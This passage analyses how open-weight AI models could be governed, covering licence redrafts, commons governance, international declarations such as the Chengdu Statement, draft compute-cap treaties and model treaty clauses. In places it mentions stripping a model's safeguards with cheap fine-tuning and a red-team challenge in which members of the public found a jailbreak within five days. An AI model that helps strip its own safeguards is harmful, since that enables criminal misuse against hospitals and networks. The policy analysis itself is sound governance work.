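Normally, only the licensor can enforce either kind of licence. A hospital attacked with a fine-tuned model cannot sue under a licence it is not a party to, and neither can its government. A licensor who wants to sue abroad has to find the user, pay for a lawsuit there and persuade the court that the licence is binding.

Public pressure can work faster than going to court. IplanRio changed its description about an hour after Nex-AGI's accusation. The pressure worked because Nex-AGI could prove that credit was missing from a public file, and because the publisher was a city government with a reputation to protect. A criminal who runs a model on a private machine to carry out banned cyberattacks leaves no such public evidence and has no such reputation to protect. Repositories can also delist models, which Chae and colleagues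 recommend for repeated, documented misuse.

### A redraft of the Apache licence

To make limits on use binding, Chae and colleagues rewrote Apache 2.0 for models. Their main changes are:

- **Subject:** The licence covers "Models", including weights, and no longer refers to "Works". Derived models include those made by fine-tuning or merging.
- **Rights:** The licensor grants permission under its intellectual property "or other rights", so the text no longer assumes that copyright protects weights.
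- **Names:** Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to create or improve another model, and distributes the result, must put the original's name at the start of the new name. This would cover distillation, too.
- **Documentation:** A derived model needs a model card, a standard information page, that says the model has changed and keeps the original's credits.
- **Acceptable use:** Users must obey the law and an attached policy, for which the redraft borrows Meta's for Llama 4. After a serious breach the licensor can end the licence at once, and the user must then stop using and distributing the model.
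- **Data:** The licence gives no rights to the training data and no assurance that the developer obtained it lawfully.

The proposal also includes a safety card, on which a developer would report which models it built on, whether it merged or distilled them, who or what supplied the feedback for safety training, how the model responds to attempts at misuse, and what nobody has tested. The card also has a box for training compute, divided at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A derived model would need a new or updated card because safety properties do not automatically carry over.

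Unlike the use policy, the safety card is not binding. The template describes itself as information, and the licence requires only the notices about changes and credit. A licensor could add a clause making a completed card a condition of passing the model on.

With such a card, IplanRio would have had to tick a box for merging and name both source models, so it would have been harder to omit Nex by accident. But the naming rule would have been awkward to apply, because the new name could not begin with both "Qwen" and "Nex".

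The redraft is clearer than a permissive licence with a separate policy, but it cannot create property rights that national law does not recognise. If copyright does not protect weights, the licence is only a contract and does not bind people who never accepted it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that violations are hard to detect and that the licence is difficult to enforce across countries. They suggest asking users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, which would also give a court evidence of acceptance. A model with such a broad use policy might lose the EU's open-source exemption.

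### Models as a commons

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes that the people who produce and depend on a model's ingredients should govern them together. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities had managed some shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries under their own rules. Many economists had expected users to ruin any shared resource unless a private owner or the state took control.

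Garrido-Merchán applies this to data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests) and energy. Parts of these arrangements already exist. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data for the people it describes. Public programmes such as Europe's EuroHPC share supercomputers, and BigScience pooled the work of building BLOOM.

Unlike a fish stock, model weights do not run out when people take copies. But computing time is scarce, and so is the labour needed to clean data, maintain files and defend a licence. The table applies Ostrom's eight principles to a shared training project.

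| Principle | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The project lists its members and what they pool | Anyone can copy the model |
| Fair balance of giving and taking | Members who supply chips or data get access | People who gave nothing have the same access |
| Collective choice | Members vote on release and licence | Members can decide only about later versions |
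| Monitoring | Members check the data and the use of computing time | Members cannot see private copies |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then loss of computing time | Only people who want to remain members have anything to lose |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | A panel decides on credit and access | The panel can still decide on credit |
| Recognition by governments | The project can form a trust, cooperative or foundation | Unchanged |
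| Nested levels | Local groups belong to national and international ones | Unchanged |

Five of Ostrom's eight principles lose most of their force once the weights are published. She distinguished a governed commons from open access, where nobody can be excluded, and published weights are much closer to open access. A group that governs a model collectively can therefore decide whether and how to release it, but cannot control its use afterwards. Collective governance could still help regulators, because a project that forms a foundation before training a model has an address, officers and a procedure for deciding on release, which an open network may lack.

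### Weights held by an international body

Others would give the most advanced models to an institution set up by states. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid such work elsewhere and share the benefits. A milder version would be a joint research centre without a monopoly, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

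The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent for international ownership. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a member state can buy reactor fuel if its normal supply fails. Each delivery reduces the reserve, but an agency that gave a member a copy of a model's weights would still have its own. It would lose control of the member's copy, however, so it would do better to keep the weights and offer hosted access to the model. This would serve countries that cannot train their own models, but would give researchers less freedom than open weights do.

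An international body would at least be a single organization to address. But it would be hard to persuade the countries with the leading developers to hand over their most valuable models.

### Should contributors be liable?

Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and so does Chae and colleagues' redraft. The disclaimer limits what users can claim from contributors, but it does not bind third parties harmed by the model, because they never accepted the licence.

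Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that people who release models for free should not be immune from claims by those the models injure. American law once gave charities similar immunity, but Choi considers that doctrine discredited. A gift can be generous and useful to society but still careless, and the injured person is no better off because the product was free.

Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, sees the limited legal protections for food and blood donors as a model for donated code. Choi explains that courts traditionally gave these donors no special treatment, and that lawmakers added the protections later. American federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent.

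The main objection is that liability would end volunteer work. Volunteers earn nothing from a project that could pay for insurance or a lawyer, so their safest response is to stop contributing. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, raises a similar concern about companies. Juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible, and insurers may then refuse to cover AI developers. The richest companies could bear the risk themselves, but smaller competitors might go out of business.

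This objection is strong for people who supply small parts of a model but weak for those who publish it. The owner of one of the 330 machines behind Pluralis-8B could not have tested the finished model or delayed its release, and tracing a particular harm to that machine's share of the training would be nearly impossible. A publisher can test the model, choose the licence and delay the release. Choi's argument is therefore convincing for publishers and for contributors who knowingly supply poisoned data, but there is little to gain from suing other contributors.

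The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Volunteers would be exempt under this approach, but Covenant-72B's participants might not be, because they received rewards for their computing power.

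## Declarations on open models: what governments have agreed so far

A shared model can have contributors in many countries, so its coordinator would benefit from a single release standard that all their governments accept. In February 2026, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Governments have since discussed open models at several meetings, more often to encourage them than to set limits.

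### The Chengdu Statement

On 23 July 2026 the digital ministers of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, issued the Chengdu Statement at a meeting in Chengdu, China. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired the meeting. APEC's members include the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Singapore. The statement reflects the ministers' consensus, according to APEC (2026). The United States had not signed the Paris declaration in support of open-source AI 17 months earlier.

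In the text on APEC's website, the ministers note the "important role of trusted open-source approaches" in innovation. They encourage members to support open-source models and projects, provided these "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". This support should respect security, data protection and intellectual property. The next day an APEC forum on AI, also in Chengdu, adopted the sentence on open-source models word for word. APEC members promised further policy dialogues on AI there, but nothing more specific.

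The ministers addressed misuse in a separate paragraph that does not mention open models. They acknowledged the deliberate misuse of AI as a risk, but expressed "deep concern" only about online scams. In another paragraph, they encouraged members to share AI technologies voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms", which leaves a state or company free to keep its weights private.

The statement defines none of its main terms. The table shows how far two governments could differ while both claimed to follow it.

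| Words in the statement | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| "open-source models" | Models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition | Any model with weights to download |
| "strong security assurance" | Independent tests, including after harmful fine-tuning | The developer's own word that the files are safe |
| "through development and deployment" | Monitoring for as long as people use the model | Tests before release and corrected versions afterwards |
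| "support" | Public money or computing time | Not banning the model |

Kimi K3 qualifies under the loose readings but not the strict ones, partly because of its licence and partly because nobody can monitor private copies. The British and American institutes published their tests of K3's hacking abilities on the day the ministers met, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. The statement contains no standard for judging those results and does not ask members to report what they do about such models.

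A precise text would have been harder to agree on, because the United States could hardly have promised to support Moonshot's K3, and China would not have accepted a definition that excluded the model. The ministers acknowledged that members take "different approaches" to AI policy, and American officials were threatening Moonshot with sanctions that same month.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

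A week before the Chengdu meeting, on the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Besides China, the founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

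Unlike APEC's statement, the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty. It makes the organisation an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Such a body can bind its members if its treaty gives it that power, but China has presented this one mainly as a means of cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 that it offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A country could use all of these without accepting any limit on what its own developers publish.

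The offer to share open models adds little by itself, because anyone can already download them. It would be more useful if the organisation also supplied the chips and engineers to run the largest ones. Members may gain more from China's promise of extra help with technology exports to them, which could also cover unpublished models.

China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts the organisation's open-source approach with an American one centred on export controls. The contrast is fair for chips but not for open weights, which American export rules exempt and China's draft rules partly cover.

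In a speech in Shanghai that week, Xi Jinping presented China as a collaborator in AI (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Yet when the commerce ministry discussed foreign access with leading developers, the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. Countries that join in the hope of a steady supply of Chinese models are therefore relying on a policy that Beijing could change.

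### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. After the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China gave no date for the dialogue, and the United States did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

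American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for the May summit, though neither government confirmed this. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes open-weight models as an unusually promising subject for cooperation, if both sides negotiate in good faith. The two countries have a common interest because a criminal group with a capable model could attack either of them.

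But Bessent's aim conflicts with open release. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including non-state actors, so a serious protocol would have to specify which models are too dangerous to publish. China wants its companies to keep publishing weights, and the American government has so far exempted open models from its own controls.

The September summit did not resolve this. It launched the AI dialogue but left technology competition unsettled, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke of "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to discuss how to notify each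 other of AI incidents.

A notice sent after an incident involving an open-weight model would come too late to prevent copying of the weights, although it could help the other country repair its systems. Notice of a planned release would be more useful. China's commerce ministry could provide it because companies must now register certain models before exporting them. The United States would have less to offer in return, since its voluntary testing framework apparently leaves out open models.

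Hedlin (2026) published *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* on the day of the September summit, complaining that American policy on open weights had received "surprisingly little attention". Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not cede the field to China. The US could do this without China's consent. But a safer American model would not stop anyone from downloading a less safe Chinese one, so it would help mainly with users who do not intend harm.

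### The United Nations and non-state actors

The UN has treated open models as both a public benefit and a security risk. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, its members counted open AI models among the "digital public goods" that can help countries develop. Three months later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution that refers to the spread of AI to non-state actors. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also weighs wider participation in AI against the risk of proliferation.

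The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied the security side of open models most closely. On 17 November it published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which argues that the risks from malicious non-state actors are growing and that policy has not kept up with the technology.

UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a related project on how such actors could obtain AI. The institute thought that earlier debate had reduced the problem to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. It therefore planned one case study on converting commercial drones into weapons and another on the misuse of open-source language models. Computing power, data, skills and costs matter to different degrees in the two cases, so a control that works for one may fail for the other. For example, customs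 officers can intercept the hardware a group has to buy for armed drones, but the group can download a small language model.

The project's second phase, in 2026, was to assess whether export controls and arms control agreements can adapt, and where national enforcement falls short. UNIDIR can recommend changes to governments and companies but cannot impose them.

Regional bodies have done less. In 2025 Southeast Asia had no coordinated policy on the military risks of open-source AI, according to RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore. The region's defence ministers issued their first joint statement on military AI early that year. Security analysts there were already worried about ChatBIT, a military tool that Chinese researchers had built on Meta's open-weight Llama model. RSIS suggests that governments did so little partly because they lacked expertise and disagreed about the threat.

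### Why smaller states resist restrictions

Few countries can afford to train an advanced model. The others can pay for hosted access or run open weights on their own machines, but only running the weights themselves protects them if a foreign company or government cuts them off. When Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026, a ministry running an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected.

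The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares hosted access to renting and open-weight models to owning. It reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American companies use through APIs. The author works for Reflection, which develops open models. The figure covers American companies, not foreign governments, but it shows how few suppliers a buyer of hosted access may have.

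Open weights also let countries adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) cites a Southeast Asian learning platform whose chatbot runs on SEA-LION, a family of open-source models for the region's languages. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) presents open source as a way for middle powers to gain influence. A country that contributes a widely used component has some say in how others build on it, even if it could never train the whole model.

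The main counter-argument is that free weights can create a new dependency. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's approach as one in which the supplier gives the model away and earns money and influence from the services around it, and compares this with the earlier expansion of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Sharma also notes that adopters hedge against this dependency. They are in a stronger position than customers of a hosted service because they can move their copy to another cloud company, but they still depend on the developer for the next version.

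This dependency is why China's draft export rules matter abroad. CNAS's October article on the draft and AI sovereignty, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, says the rules may mark a shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. If officials stopped granting automatic licences for open releases, a ministry in Jakarta could keep its copy of K3 indefinitely, but the model would fall further behind newer ones each month, and the ministry would have to find and fix its weaknesses alone.

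*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) starts from the Chengdu meeting and examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether governments could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The effect on sovereignty depends mostly on the ban's scope. A general ban would take away the only models that many countries can run independently. A limit on the few most capable models would harm these countries much less, because hospitals and tax offices rarely need such models and few small states have the chips to run them.

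Smaller states may still distrust a narrow limit, since the countries proposing it would probably keep their own closed models. Nuclear diplomacy faced a similar problem, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states that gave up nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. A treaty on weights would probably need a comparable offer.

### What a declaration can do

Governments can use a declaration to define terms before attaching duties to them, which is often easier than agreeing on the duties. In September Trump and Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House. A shared definition of an open-source model would be more useful, and APEC's digital ministers could adopt one when they meet in Viet Nam in 2027.

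A non-binding agreement can also get governments to report to each other regularly. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not legally binding, exchange information about exports. APEC's members could agree to tell each other about planned releases of models above a given size and to share test results.

Some declarations later become treaties. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, and most of those principles became binding in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A treaty on open weights would be harder to agree on, because companies already compete over them and governments want their own companies to win.

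Until that happens, no state can enforce a declaration against another. Suppose criminals used K3 to shut down a hospital in Peru, an APEC member. Peru could not accuse China of breaking the Chengdu Statement, because the ministers only encouraged members to act. APEC's members also take part as economies rather than states, which is why Hong Kong and Taiwan can both belong. Without a breach of international law, Peru would have no right to take countermeasures.

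Peru would have to rely on another rule, such as due diligence. The statement might help Peru a little, because a state's duty depends partly on what it knew, and China's minister had acknowledged the risk of deliberate misuse. But China could reply that Peru's minister had joined the others in encouraging China to support open-source models.

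## Draft treaties: clauses on publishing, contributing and holding

Peru could accuse China of a breach if both had joined a treaty that limited open release. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have published draft agreements on advanced AI. The drafts mainly aim to prevent disasters from future systems far more capable than today's, so they regulate training in more detail than the publication of weights.

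### Miotti's ban on possession and use

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes the strictest rule. Each member state would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, by both civilians and armed forces. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. Members would review the upper limit at least once a year.

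The ban covers publishing weights, though it doesn't mention it, because publishing is a way of transferring them. It also has no exemption for models that are already public. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. If Brazil joined the treaty, an engineer there who had downloaded K2 in 2025 and still had a copy would be breaking the law, even if they never used it. Brazil could give people time to delete their copies, but it would have no record of who had them.

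How the limit applies to derived models is less clear. It depends on the compute "required to develop" a system, which probably includes training the original model. If so, a version of K2 fine-tuned on data that fits on one laptop would also be illegal. A small model distilled from K2 might be legal, because its own training could stay far below the limit.

The draft also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the definition, read literally, would exclude much of their training.

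Each member would have to test emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model. The draft's example is withdrawing API access, which works for a hosted model but not for one that people have downloaded. States that don't join would have no duties. Members would report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, where China, France or the United States could veto any response.

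### The MIRI draft: limits on further training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that old copies will remain in use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft has four main limits:

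- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, or with more memory, must be in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Since many of their weights are public, they consider it infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to prevent large modifications. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so the limit on further training works out at

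10²³ / (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens

or about 520 billion. Inspectors would have to approve anything above 52 billion. The draft would therefore keep people from turning K2 into a much stronger general model, but removing its safeguards takes so little training that someone could still do it without telling anyone.

The chip limit does more to restrict the use of very large models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and K3's weights take up 1,560. An owner could legally keep a copy of K3 on a drive but, unless they compressed it further, would normally have to run it in a monitored facility. K2 needs only about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so its owner could run it in private.

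The draft bans publishing certain research, but no article forbids publishing the weights of a model that the inspectors have approved. States must not let anyone publish, fund, teach or host prohibited research, which could include methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban could also cover methods for decentralised training, and therefore the research behind Covenant-72B, the model that strangers trained together over the internet. The list of forbidden acts is long so that a project cannot avoid the ban by hiring a programmer in one country to operate chips in another. This list is the closest any of these drafts comes to a rule on contributors.

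States that don't join would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities. But a non-member could keep offering old weights for download without breaking any of the limits.

### Audits and pauses

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers exceed a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

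A pause can prevent an open release if it begins before the weights are uploaded. It can do nothing about K3, because its development is finished and private parties already have copies. A fine-tune that uses little compute would not reach a compute threshold by itself, so the auditors would have to consider likely modifications when they examined the original model. They could do this if the developer let them fine-tune the model themselves.

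The institutes would also have to trust each other. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the American institute might have to accept a Chinese report on Moonshot's next model. Scholefield and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states outside the system. This would hurt a company that sells hosted access, but it would be less effective against free weights, because nobody has to buy them.

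Such a treaty must also settle what happens when tests are inconclusive. The UK institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that does not show a dangerous ability in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that does may still be of little use to a criminal. Requiring the authorities to prove danger will let some dangerous models through, while requiring developers to prove safety may mean that few models ever qualify.

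### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a tiered system that puts the burden on the developer, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Precedent and commercial pressure should not count as reasons to open it. More capable models could still be shared under the right conditions. For example, a developer might begin with hosted access, then give copies to vetted laboratories, and publish the weights after further tests.

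This proposal suits open-weight models better than a limit on training, because it regulates publication, which nobody can reverse. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, and the proposal would address that too. But it is a proposal for standards and policy, not a treaty, and it would need national laws to back it. It also can't help with models that are already public.

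It is hard to decide what counts as demonstrated safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past one system's safeguards. None found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A developer cannot correct published copies after such a discovery, so evidence about safeguards should count for little in a decision to publish. Tests of what the model can do without safeguards are more relevant.

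### Three model clauses

The clauses below are meant to combine the more workable parts of these drafts with lessons from existing law. They depend on an annex that lists dangerous capabilities, such as completing an attack on a defended company network. Each capability would have a published test, run after an attempt to remove the model's safeguards.

1. **Publishing.** Each party shall forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to publish the weights of a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or that the publisher knows to have a listed capability, without giving the national regulator 60 days' notice and test results. Training that went into an already public model does not count. The regulator may stop publication only by proving to a court, within the 60 days, that the model has a listed capability. Weights that were public before the treaty took effect are exempt.
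2. **Contributing.** Each party shall require the organiser of a training run expected to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP to register it before it begins and to name whoever will decide on publication. People who supply data, code or computing power are exempt unless they know that the organiser plans to publish unlawfully. The party shall share the register with the other parties.
3. **Possessing.** Each party shall make it a crime to hold the weights of a model with a listed capability in order to commit a serious offence or help someone else commit one. Research, testing and defence need no permit. The party shall set a maximum sentence of at least four years and help other parties gather evidence.

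The third clause follows the intent requirement in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. Its rule on maximum sentences matches the threshold at which the UN cybercrime convention requires states to cooperate. The table applies all three clauses to invented cases.

| | Large new model | Small fine-tune | Old copy on a private drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A French company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | After its release, a Kenyan clinic adapts it with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | An engineer in Brazil has kept K3 since July 2026 |
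| Publishing | Notice, tests and a 60-day wait | Free, unless the clinic knows the result has a listed capability | Free, because K3 was already public |
| Contributing | The company registers before training | No registration | Does not apply |
| Possessing | Lawful without a criminal purpose | Lawful without a criminal purpose | Lawful without a criminal purpose |

A compute threshold alone would not distinguish the clinic from a criminal group that adapted the French model for attacks. Under these clauses, the group would have to give notice before publishing if it knew that its version had a listed capability, and it would commit a crime by keeping that version to use in attacks.

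To publish K3 on 27 July under the 60-day wait, Moonshot would have had to notify the Chinese regulator by 28 May, seven weeks before it announced the model.

The publishing clause has at least one loophole. A developer could publish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, train it with another 9 × 10²⁴, and publish the result without notice, because each step is below the threshold. Counting all earlier training would close the loophole, but then every hobbyist who fine-tuned a large public model would have to notify a regulator. The capability test covers the worst cases, but only if the developer has tested the model and knows the result. Requiring developers to test any model with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP of new training would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

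### Freedom of expression and the right to science

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to share "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". This certainly covers papers about training methods. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, does not appear to have decided whether it also covers model weights, but the wording is broad enough that a treaty's drafters should assume it might.

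A state may restrict this freedom if the restriction passes three tests. The publishing clause does fairly well on the first two:

- **Law:** The restriction must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A FLOP threshold meets this standard. A list of capabilities meets it only if the tests are public.
- **Aim:** The restriction must protect the rights of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Preventing attacks on hospitals or the spread of biological weapons qualifies.
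- **Necessity:** The state must show a direct connection between the publication and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that works.

Necessity is the hardest test to meet. Training compute is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, so the clause uses it only to require notice. The regulator needs evidence about the model itself to stop publication. K3's July results would probably not have been enough, because it completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, on a network without defenders. The case would be much stronger for a model that regularly broke into defended networks. An order against publication would still let the developer offer hosted access and give copies to vetted researchers.

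An order is also easier to justify as necessary when more states have joined the treaty. If a company in a state outside the treaty has already published an equally capable model, blocking the publication of a French one protects few people, and a court should be reluctant to allow it.

Miotti's ban on possession would be much harder to defend, because it applies to everyone who holds a large model, regardless of what the model can do or why they want it. A weakness of the MIRI draft's research ban is that a researcher might not know in advance whether a paper was legal. The ban covers work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and the head of the treaty's technical body could change its boundaries immediately, for up to thirty days.

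*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bans an even wider range of research, including any improvement to the efficiency of leading models. It deals better with delays by the treaty's agency, at least for training, because a developer may go ahead with a planned run if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

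Under the right to science in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, everyone is entitled to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and states must respect the freedom that research requires. A limit on publishing affects both, particularly in countries that cannot train their own models. States could reduce the harm by guaranteeing researchers access to withheld models and by helping poorer countries use them. Miotti's draft includes a promise to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally but leaves the measures to later negotiations.

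The three leading countries in open-weight development have different obligations under the two covenants. France is a party to both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second.

### Falling training costs and limits on research

A treaty based on compute becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After t years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need

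10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

The compute required falls below 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years. By then, someone with 16 H100s could train such a model in about a week without approval. If the compute required fell to a sixth each year instead, this would take about 2.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required to about a seventh.

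Members could respond by lowering the thresholds, as all three drafts allow or recommend. But each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under supervision, and eventually people with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a limit on compute effective for decades. Their argument is sound if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for that long. A treaty that only sought to delay the release of dangerous weights until defenders were ready could work without restricting research.

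Violations of such a ban would also be hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 verification methods. Eight are meant to find or deter secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five monitor the use of known chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. One model is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

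For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Laboratories could also submit papers for review before publication. Testing new models for unexplained gains in ability might also reveal that someone had used forbidden research. Open-weight models would be especially easy to test, since any government could download them and test them without the developer's help.

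The hardest problem is secret data centres. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need more chips to confirm its results, which would make it easier to detect. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. AI systems that do research without people would make detection harder, because a secret project would need chips but no human experts who might reveal it.

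The draft treaties would prevent some research, most of it by honest researchers. The MIRI draft permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, allows exceptions for safety tests, and lets researchers continue to study large models that are already public. These concessions are substantial, but a method for training a better medical model may also improve general models, so officials would have to decide many borderline cases. Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Miotti's draft would not ban research as such, but its ban on possession would take away the large public models that independent researchers study.

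### Who would control the models

A ban on publishing leaves the strongest models with the companies and governments that already have them. The MIRI draft would concentrate power further, because its governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Those two countries would decide which training runs could go ahead in all other countries.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The agreement would prevent this and leave time to create better institutions. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't address the concern of a government in Jakarta or Nairobi that mainly wants a model nobody can switch off.

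The version on the book's website deals with this better. Its council would have ten members elected from different regions, plus the five permanent members of the Security Council, who would have no veto. Most decisions would need only a majority. The United States and China would probably find this version harder to accept. A narrow publishing rule would reduce the problem under either council, because smaller states could keep downloading any model without a listed capability.

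### Leaving the agreement

States are more willing to join a treaty if they can leave it. The MIRI draft has no end date and lets a member withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, the state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. A government that left because it feared falling behind would be unlikely to comply willingly.

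Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. The notice period is short so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

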